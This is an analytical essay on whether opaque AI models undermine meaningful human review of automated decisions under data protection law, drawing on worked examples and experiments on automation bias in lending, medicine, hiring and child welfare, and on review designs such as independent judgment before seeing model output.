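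A reliable explanation of the model might still help her by showing her which entries to check. She might then find 7 of the wrong refusals instead of 6, which would leave 7.5 errors. The explanation would improve her review, but the review was already meaningful without it.

The override rate is almost useless as a measure of review quality here, because the careful reviewer and the random one have the same rate. Green points out that some guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are solely automated, so reviewers are in effect expected to disagree routinely. A lender that responded by setting a 10% override target could meet it with random overrides, and its customers would be worse off than if the reviewers had accepted every algorithmic decision.

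The review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer's doubts are accurate enough for the model she is reviewing. Let $w$ be the share of refusals that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong refusals she spots and $f$ the share of right refusals she doubts. Errors fall only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-w}{w}$$

In the example, the left side is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 and the right side is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, so she narrowly passes. If she doubted 7% of the correct refusals instead of 5%, errors would rise to 10.3. Random overrides always give a ratio of 1, so they reduce errors only when the model is wrong more than half the time.

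The threshold also rises as models improve. Suppose the lender buys a better model, and only 5 of its 100 refusals are wrong. The same reviewer, working just as carefully, corrects 3 of the wrong refusals but also reverses 4.75 correct ones, so errors rise from 5 to 6.75. But if the lender counts a wrongful refusal as twice as serious as a wrongful loan, the total harm falls from 10 to 8.75 and the review is still worthwhile.

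It would be odd to conclude that a reviewer stopped being meaningfully involved when her employer bought a better model, since she still makes the same judgments and can still change the result. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions, but it says its paper offers no legal interpretation. The legal tests depend on whether a competent person considered the case and could affect the outcome. A reviewer can satisfy them and still make the decisions slightly less accurate, which is a reason to doubt the value of her review but not her involvement in the decision.

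A real lender could not fill in this table so easily, because it never learns which of the 100 people it refused would have repaid. It would have to estimate its reviewers' accuracy from cases with known answers.

### The cost of starting again

The Dutch regulator would reply that, without insight into the model, the careful reviewer has to redo the whole assessment and so loses the time the model was meant to save.

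According to this reply, the review is possible but too expensive. The reply therefore cannot support the strong version of the argument, but it gives some support to the conditional version. An organisation that will not fund a full reassessment has to give its reviewers enough insight into the model to make a shorter review meaningful. Otherwise, the review is probably token.

A deeper worry is that redoing the model's work makes the model pointless. Green raises it in discussing *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which a judge had seen a COMPAS risk score before sentencing. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if judges may use scores only for outcomes they would have reached anyway, they have no reason to use them. A loan officer who decides every case from scratch arguably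 has no reason to use a model either.

The worked example partly answers this. The model and the reviewer use different evidence, so they make different mistakes, and together they make fewer than the model does alone. The model still contributes because the reviewer accepts its recommendation unless her own evidence gives her a reason to doubt it.

But a reviewer needs evidence that was not available to the model. Governments and companies usually adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff do. Green argues that in such cases, judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also accepts that evaluating an algorithm can be more complex than making the decision. A reviewer who has only the model's data, and predicts less well from it, can form her own view but has little reason to prefer it to the model's prediction.

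Seeing the recommendation can also compromise the officer's independence. Green cites studies in which people shown a risk score gave more weight to risk without realising it. If she reads "high risk" before opening the payslips, she may look for reasons to agree, and what looks like a full reassessment would then partly reflect the model's output.

Some reviewers cannot get independent evidence. Suppose a bank's model reads thousands of card payments and flags an account for closure. The employee sees the same payments and a score, and the bank forbids her to contact the customer in case it alerts a fraudster. If she can't tell which payments raised the score, she has no basis for agreeing or disagreeing. Premise 2 is close to true here, because she can assess only the model's own grounds. The opacity argument is therefore strongest where the reviewer has only the output and the data behind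 it, and much weaker for decisions about loans, jobs or benefit claims, where she can ask the person.

### How much understanding is enough

Premise 3 is true if "knowing why" means following every step of a large model's calculation. But a reviewer usually needs only a reason to trust or distrust one recommendation, and some of the best reasons come from general facts about the model.

The ICO's guidance describes two common causes of error in machine-learning systems. One is that the person is an outlier, whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data. The other is a design choice, such as grouping ages into bands such as 20 to 39. An officer can look for both kinds of error without tracing the model's calculations, provided that the developers have told her about the training data and the design choices. If she knows that the training data contained few people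 with foreign credit histories, she has a reason to look closely at an applicant who has just returned from ten years abroad. If she knows about the age bands, she can ask whether a 39-year-old with a mortgage and two children should be grouped with students.

The EDPS accepts that explanations can show how a system generally works, but warns that they tend to clarify routine decisions and may not expose the model's limits in unusual cases, where oversight matters most. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model seem credible. This is a serious objection to relying on an explanation tool alone, but it has less force when the reviewer knows who was missing from the training data, since that knowledge is about the unusual cases.

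The EDPS would like systems to detect such cases and refer them to a person. For example, a system that checks benefit claims should alert an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The EDPS warns organisations not to assume that systems will do this, because a system may detect high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for referring the case.

A version of premise 3 predates modern machine learning. The EDPS quotes a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the human monitor of an automatic control system "has been given an impossible task". In her account, the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions are acceptable. But her operator has to keep up with a running machine, while a lender's employee does not have to review a loan application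 in real time. The law may also require only that the employee judge whether a refusal is acceptable, with the applicant's payslips at hand.

### Opacity in human decisions

Another objection to the whole argument is that human decisions are opaque too. Long before there were models, loan officers refused people, often for reasons nobody could inspect. If opacity prevents meaningful assessment, a manager could not meaningfully review a junior colleague's recommendation either, because she can't directly observe the colleague's thinking.

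The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens partly accepts this. It says that human decision-making is not always better or more transparent, and that a person's judgment is sometimes only a feeling. In its example, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then sees that an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. She begins to doubt herself because her impression is harder to explain than a precise score, even though the score may be no better founded. Her own judgment seems more opaque than the algorithm's, which makes her less willing to override it.

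The usual reply is that people can be questioned and held responsible. The manager can ask her colleague why he recommended refusal, and give him a new fact to see whether he changes his mind. She can also rerun a model with a new input, and if it is a language model she can question it, though its answers may misreport what led to the recommendation. But she can discipline her colleague if he has been careless, and she has no way to hold a model responsible. This loss of responsibility is what worried the drafters of the rule.

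The reply is a good one, but it doesn't quite support premise 2. To answer for a refusal, the loan officer needs reasons of her own that the applicant can dispute, such as that the applicant's rent takes up two-thirds of her income. Saying that the model gave the applicant a low score is not much of an answer, even if the officer can add that the score came mostly from input 47. The officer can be responsible for her own assessment without understanding the model's.

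Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police had relied on an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief saying that "what failed was a horrible investigation". Yet the chief and the companies had deployed a system that the chief himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks human oversight policies encourage this, because they make frontline staff answerable for faults they did not create and can't easily detect. Respondents to the Dutch consultation similarly warned that a reviewer's involvement can legitimise a system while making it less accountable.

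If the lender's employee has no insight into the model, no other evidence and two minutes per file, she has no real chance to assess the decision. It would be especially unfair for her signature to make her responsible for it.

### When understanding makes no difference

Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that human review can fail even when reviewers understand the system, contrary to what the opacity argument implies. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the income that benefit claimants had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, the staff responsible for checking the notices had, in theory, both the power and the understanding to override the system. Many processed the notices without proper review because management targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, a problem that an interpretable model would not have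 solved.

Green argues more broadly that people are generally poor at deciding when to override an algorithm, and that explanations have not made them better at it. If so, the doubts about human review extend to transparent systems such as scorecards. Supporters of the strong version can therefore cite Green for the claim that human review often fails to protect people, but not for the claim that opacity is the reason.

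Green also opposes letting government algorithms decide alone. Under his alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for the decision at all, with evidence that any planned human review works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use without frequent overrides, Green would have the agency improve or drop it.

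Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, also focus mainly on the organisation, but give the reviewer a larger role. They call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right" and say that human intervention will not work without human governance. They argue that organisations should carry out a data protection impact assessment before introducing human intervention, and keep using the assessment throughout the system's life. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* builds on their work and calls for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, warning that without this, oversight could leave the people affected worse off.

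The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and treat the system as if it were operating on its own. The presumption depends on how staff behave, so it would cover a transparent scorecard that everyone follows but might not cover an opaque model that officers regularly check against the file. This is advice on good practice and does not change the legal burden of proof.

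Palmiotto doubts that so much should depend on whether a decision is classified as solely automated. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined some applicants more closely as a result. When campaigners challenged the tool in court, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto argues that a system can violate fundamental rights even when a human takes the final decision, and that the law should assess it by what it automates and which rights that puts at risk. The strong version of the opacity argument would protect more people by classifying more decisions as solely automated. Under Palmiotto's approach, a visa applicant could challenge the sorting itself, without showing that the official who later refused the visa had no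 real part in the decision.

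## Evidence on how people review model outputs

Researchers have tested Green's claim that people are poor at deciding when to override an algorithm. They have run experiments on doctors, recruiters, bankers and thousands of online workers, and studied a few groups of public employees in their ordinary jobs. Reviewers often miss a model's errors, even when they have the training and information to catch them. Those who do catch errors usually have information about the case that the model lacked or got wrong. Showing people how a model works has made little difference on average, and has sometimes made them worse at spotting its errors.

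Agreement with a model reveals little about the quality of a review, so many experimenters plant errors and count how many people accept them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which someone first reaches the right answer and then switches to the system's wrong one. This excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway.

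Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction by disregarding a system's output even when it would be useful, a tendency called algorithm aversion. A loan officer with this tendency might approve many applicants whom the model correctly rejected.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the suggestions unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

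*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

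These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower performance on the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, and no group worked without advice. A physician who ignored a wrong suggestion still lacked the correct one that the other group received, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of correct advice.

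The physicians could compare each of ChatGPT's suggestions with the case description, so they did not need to know how it had reached them. They had also received the kind of training that the ICO wants reviewers to have. But they seem to have lacked a signal of when to be suspicious. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in which cues about the model's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

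Long experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

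| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not show how participants would have done without any suggestion. A real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and it is unclear whether rarer errors would be easier or harder to catch.

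The result still casts doubt on the view that a reviewer with her own evidence does not need to understand the model. The radiologists could see the image, yet many rated it wrongly. Likewise, the refused applicant's payslips can help her only if the employee reads them with an open mind after seeing the score.

However, clinicians don't always defer to model outputs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of them. In other studies, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing a system make an error, even when its performance was within the expected range.

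### Recruiters and bankers who knew the model was biased

The study closest to the refused loan is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional was shown 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

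One group decided without AI, another received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, based on LIME explanations. In Gaudeul and colleagues' example, the model marks one applicant up for being male and the other down for being female.

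The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without a model, they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model. The generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italian applicants.

Yet they did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Recommendations that most people often ignored still shifted the overall pattern of decisions against women.

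A lack of information about the model can't explain this failure, since the professionals knew that the generic model used gender and could see it doing so. But every group that had AI saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have discriminated more without them.

Participants who accepted discriminatory recommendations may have understood them well and followed them partly for the money. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model than they did by making their own choices. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary, reports that professionals in the follow-up interviews and workshops often put their company's interests before fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations. Only 13 of the professionals took part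 in the follow-up, and all had volunteered, so their views may not be typical.

### Whether understanding the model helps

A November 2026 parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether explanations make people less inclined to agree with a model. The 48 participants decided whether to grant parole, both with an AI recommendation alone and with an added explanation about its fairness. They agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the explanation and 56.6% with it.

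The difference is small enough to be due to chance, since the reported statistics are compatible with anything from a rise in agreement of about 2 points to a fall of almost 7. The measure also counted agreement with both correct and incorrect recommendations, so it does not show whether participants caught more errors. As the title indicates, the explanations did improve fairness. This can happen without any change in overall agreement if people change which recommendations they accept.

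An older set of experiments tested error detection more directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in total to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The model had either two or eight inputs, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in nearly every case, the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

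Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model understood it in the sense that they were better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, and transparency made people worse at correcting bad predictions.

The bad prediction was for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and took no account of how few bedrooms there were, so its estimate was much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights had the information to work this out, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to American averages, gave the same result.

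Too much information seems to have caused the difference between the clear and black-box models. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out the apartments with odd layouts. People with clear models also corrected errors better if they had made their own estimates first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found a similar benefit among trainee teachers.

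The results show that disclosing a model's workings can distract reviewers. However, the black box in these experiments was a simple model with its weights hidden, so the results do not show that people review a deep neural network as well as they review a scorecard. Participants also received a fixed payment regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to study the weights carefully.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, paid 1,626 online workers for accuracy on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

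On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. With the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, people were right 89% of the time. When the software also highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation, they were right 88% of the time. Working with the AI improved people's accuracy, but adding the highlighting did not improve it further.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations for the logic questions were short arguments that the researchers had adapted from a test-preparation book or written themselves, including arguments for wrong answers. These arguments did not describe how the model had reached its answer, but they could still persuade participants.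 A language model's fluent reasons for refusing an applicant could mislead a loan officer in a similar way.

The exception was the book reviews, where people who saw explanations of the AI's answer did about 5% better when it was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. Participants were told after every answer whether they had been right, but a lender's employee does not find out whether refusing an applicant was right.

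Explanations often looked more helpful in earlier research because studies compared people who had AI help with people who had none. Bansal and colleagues list eight such studies, and in each one the AI alone would have done better than people using it. In one of them, a loan-default experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people with a model's help closed about 68% of the gap between unaided human performance and the model's.

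### When people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, as in the lender's office, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes results from different tasks comparable. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result.

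The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
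|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did little better than chance at telling real hotel reviews from fake ones. They had almost no basis for correcting the AI, and their involvement lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. In the bird task, they knew enough to tell when the AI was probably wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

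For a lender, this means the loan officer's knowledge of lending may matter more than her knowledge of the model. It also means a reviewer who sees only the data the model used, and predicts less accurately from it than the model does, will probably make the decisions worse. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, so the averages may have changed, but as models improve, people alone will outperform them on fewer tasks.

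### Job centres in Poland and a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania

Field studies show how people act when the decisions are real and their employer is watching. The Polish job-centre algorithm is a good test of the opacity argument because it was simple. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, staff interviewed each job seeker, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose a category. Anyone with the scoring table could have checked the result by hand.

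Staff still seldom overrode the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study the system, and found that staff were reluctant to do so even though they were critical of the algorithm. The researchers point to policy and to conditions in the job centres, which fits the accounts of heavy workloads and monitoring. Excessive trust in computers can hardly explain the reluctance, given the staff's criticism.

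They also found that some staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, an adviser could influence the outcome by nudging a job seeker towards a higher-scoring answer, and the records would show no override. The low number of recorded changes therefore understates staff's influence, though a job centre would struggle to prove this hidden influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. Her framework covers four influences on oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

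In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff used a much less transparent system and often disagreed with it. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of items of administrative data. It did not explain the score or show which items had raised it. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, which a worker could skip only with a supervisor's approval.

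A software fault then created an accidental experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes showed a miscalculated score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the workers had done.

The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool actually marked as mandatory, and only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

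They were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their choices, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

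De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this mainly to the workers' access to other information. The workers heard the calls themselves, and could look up a family's history in the county's records even when the tool had wrongly counted it as zero. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. They may have corrected the tool's errors without realising it was faulty, for example by deciding to investigate after hearing a worrying call.

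De-Arteaga and colleagues can't say whether an explanation would have helped. It might have exposed the fault by showing a family with no recorded history, or it might have discouraged workers from checking the original records. New staff who have always worked with the tool might also be worse at correcting its errors.

Workers still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, although the calls may have justified some of those investigations. Outside the highest range of scores, there was no similarly clear sign that workers corrected scores that were too high. The study was retrospective, so it can't separate the effects of experience, access to records and the supervisor rule.

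The comparison shows that a transparent system does not ensure real review, and that people can still review a score meaningfully when it comes without an explanation. It does not prove that opacity is harmless, since the two agencies differed in many ways.

### How much review organisations report

Little is known about how typical either agency is. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, concludes that oversight practices vary widely among organisations that use AI. It cites a UK government survey in which 84% of these organisations said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. About one in six therefore said they check outputs but did not report significant checking.

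The survey covered AI in general, including uses that involve no decisions about people. Its figures were also self-reported by organisations. The Polish job centres could truthfully have said that an adviser was able to check every result, without showing how rarely advisers changed one.

The ICO also notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" rather than automated decision-making because a person is involved. In UK financial services, 55% of AI applications involve some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those are fully autonomous. When the decisions are significant, the legal status of most of the rest depends on human reviewers whose work nobody outside the firm has measured.

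### Causes other than opacity

A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation because they cannot understand the model, or because they are tired, rushed, badly paid or too trusting. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats automation bias, algorithm aversion, workload and authority separately in its guidance. The research supports this separation, because all four can undermine the review of even a simple model.

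Effort is one such cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A lender creates the same problem, whether it uses a scorecard or a neural network, if its software requires a written justification for every approval but only one click for a refusal.

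Misplaced trust is another reason people miss a model's errors. In the same experiment, people with a favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer errors. The 10 correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study may have had a similar effect on the radiologists. Opacity could contribute indirectly to misplaced trust, since someone who can't inspect a model has to judge it by its record. But participants in the apartment experiments could inspect the model and still followed its worst prediction too closely.

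It is unclear whether time pressure makes reviewers over-rely on model outputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which it may have done so, while *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the findings as inconsistent and perhaps dependent on the task. The legal objection to very high quotas does not depend on the answer, because a reviewer needs time to read the file whether or not time pressure makes her trust the score more.

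Incentives may explain some of the more alarming laboratory results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Those four all gave experts tasks that suited their work. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. Where experts did realistic tasks, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker. The results from the physicians in Pakistan are a reason for caution, since they were qualified doctors diagnosing patients, though only on paper.

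Checking an output can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the model's complexity. A radiologist can in principle establish whether a tumour is there, but nobody can establish today whether a loan applicant will default next year. A refusal based on a three-line rule is therefore as hard to verify as one based on a network with millions of weights. Researchers disagree about how this affects reviewers. The 2025 survey suggests that predicting the future increases automation bias because the task is harder, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on algorithm aversion has concerned such predictions.

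Very little of this research isolates the effect of opacity. An experiment that did so would compare similar reviewers using a readable model and a truly complex one, with the same model errors, time, pay and case files. The apartment experiments come closest, and in them people who could see inside the model did worse. The claim that opacity prevents meaningful review therefore has little experimental support, but no one has shown that opacity leaves review unharmed either.

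### From laboratory tasks to the legal test

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, which is not the legal test. The JRC's professionals frequently departed from the models' outputs, and their choices determined who got the job or the loan. If the test is whether reviewers had real influence, many of these professionals might count as meaningfully involved, even though their involvement did not prevent discrimination.

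Laboratory tasks also remove much of the information a good reviewer would use. The participants who priced apartments couldn't visit them, and the bankers couldn't telephone an applicant or ask for another payslip. In most of the experiments, reviewers could learn nothing about the case beyond what was on the screen. The opacity argument is strongest under these conditions, so poor results there don't necessarily apply to a loan officer who interviews applicants. The hotline workers got information of their own from the calls, and their results were among the best.

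Results from experiments with planted errors are also hard to apply to ordinary work, where errors may be less frequent. The researchers altered half of the suggestions given to one group of physicians and 12 of the last 40 given to the radiologists. A lender's model may be wrong in only a few cases out of a hundred, and its employee may go for days without seeing an error. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks, processes and participants in their sample may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. But researchers could not ethically test hotline workers by giving them false scores about real children, which is why the accidental fault in Allegheny County was so informative.

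Even a perfectly realistic experiment would produce an average, but the law classifies each decision individually. Suppose a study of loan officers found that they missed 60% of a model's errors. An applicant who was refused a loan could cite the study to argue that the lender should not assume its reviewers are attentive, but it would not establish whether the officer reviewing her application read her file. To determine that, a court would need evidence from the lender, such as notes on the application, the time the officer spent on it and what had happened to colleagues who disagreed with the score.

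Even general findings can rebut a lender's general claim that its review must be meaningful because it trained its staff and showed them explanations. The physicians and the JRC's professionals are good counterexamples. Lawmakers have begun to take account of such research. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, explicitly mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that choice.

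## Ways to organise review around an opaque model

In most of these experiments, people saw a model's recommendation next to the data it had used, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. Organisations can arrange review differently, and most of the alternatives give the reviewer some basis for her decision other than the model's reasons. They respond to the claim that she can't assess a recommendation without knowing those reasons. A lender could also switch to a model that people can understand, but these arrangements are for organisations that keep an opaque one.

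### Information the model lacks

The most direct change is to give the reviewer evidence that the model never received, such as an interview or a telephone call. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field trial of this approach in Colorado child protection, which ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Teams of social workers received a risk score for some reported families, chosen at random, and no score for others. The score, from 1 to 20, reflected the likelihood that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The model drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, which each team heard in full before consulting the score. The social workers knew what data the model used, but nobody told them why a particular score was high or low.

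Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams investigated about as many families as before, and did not investigate high-scoring families more often. They shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk for other reasons. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often, which suggests that seeing the score led them to consider the allegation alongside the family's history. A European court applying the SCHUFA test to such a process would struggle to find that the score played a determining role, because the teams investigated high- and low-scoring families at similar rates.

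The result has limits. A broader index of harm fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The model was a form of logistic regression, much simpler than a deep network, but the teams saw only its score, so its simplicity gave them no extra insight.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports two experiments that added interviews conducted by a language model to hiring. One varied whether recruiters saw a report on the interview, and the other made the interview a required step in a live hiring process. Candidates shortlisted with the interview information passed the final human interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in the other. Both estimates are imprecise, and the larger one is compatible with no improvement.

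Much of the burden fell on applicants, since 75% of those invited did not complete the interview. The design also has a legal weakness, because the interview ratings come from a model too. A recruiter who reads only the ratings has two model scores and no evidence of her own. To get that evidence, she would have to read or hear the answers.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Extra evidence helps less if the reviewer reads it with a score already in mind. Cognitive forcing designs interrupt automatic agreement, for example by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own judgment. This lets her assess the applicant without needing an explanation of the model.

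*AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that such designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias. The failure was clearest among participants who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

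A reviewer can still abandon her first judgment as soon as the score appears. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure that prevents this. A person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the model's output.

Suppose each person is right with probability $p$, the model is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. The procedure is then right with probability

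$$pq + p^2(1-q) + (1-p)qp$$

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the model 80%, and a second person decides whenever the first person and the model disagree. The first person and the model are both right in 56% of cases. The second person correctly sides with the first person in another 9.8% and with the model in another 16.8%, so the final decision is right about 83% of the time. That is better than a person or the model alone, but 38% of cases need a second person.

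Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. They recombined judgments people had already made, so nobody actually worked under the procedure. On average, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the model's advice. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with an explanation. The three comparisons in which it did worse all involved detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance. Second readers were needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

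The procedure did better on average because the models were right 77% of the time, but it gave less protection to the people the model got wrong. When the model wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. People who received the model's advice directly kept their own correct answer in 80% of such cases. People and models tend to find the same cases hard, so their errors are not independent.

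The procedure is still strong evidence of human involvement, because an employer using it could reject someone only if at least one person had reached that conclusion without seeing the model's output.

### Using the model for one part of the decision

A lender could also use its model only to prepare information for the loan officer, not to recommend approval or refusal. For example, the model might total an applicant's income and regular spending from three months of bank statements. The officer would check the totals against the statements, which she can do without knowing how the neural network produced them, and then decide for herself whether the applicant can afford the loan.

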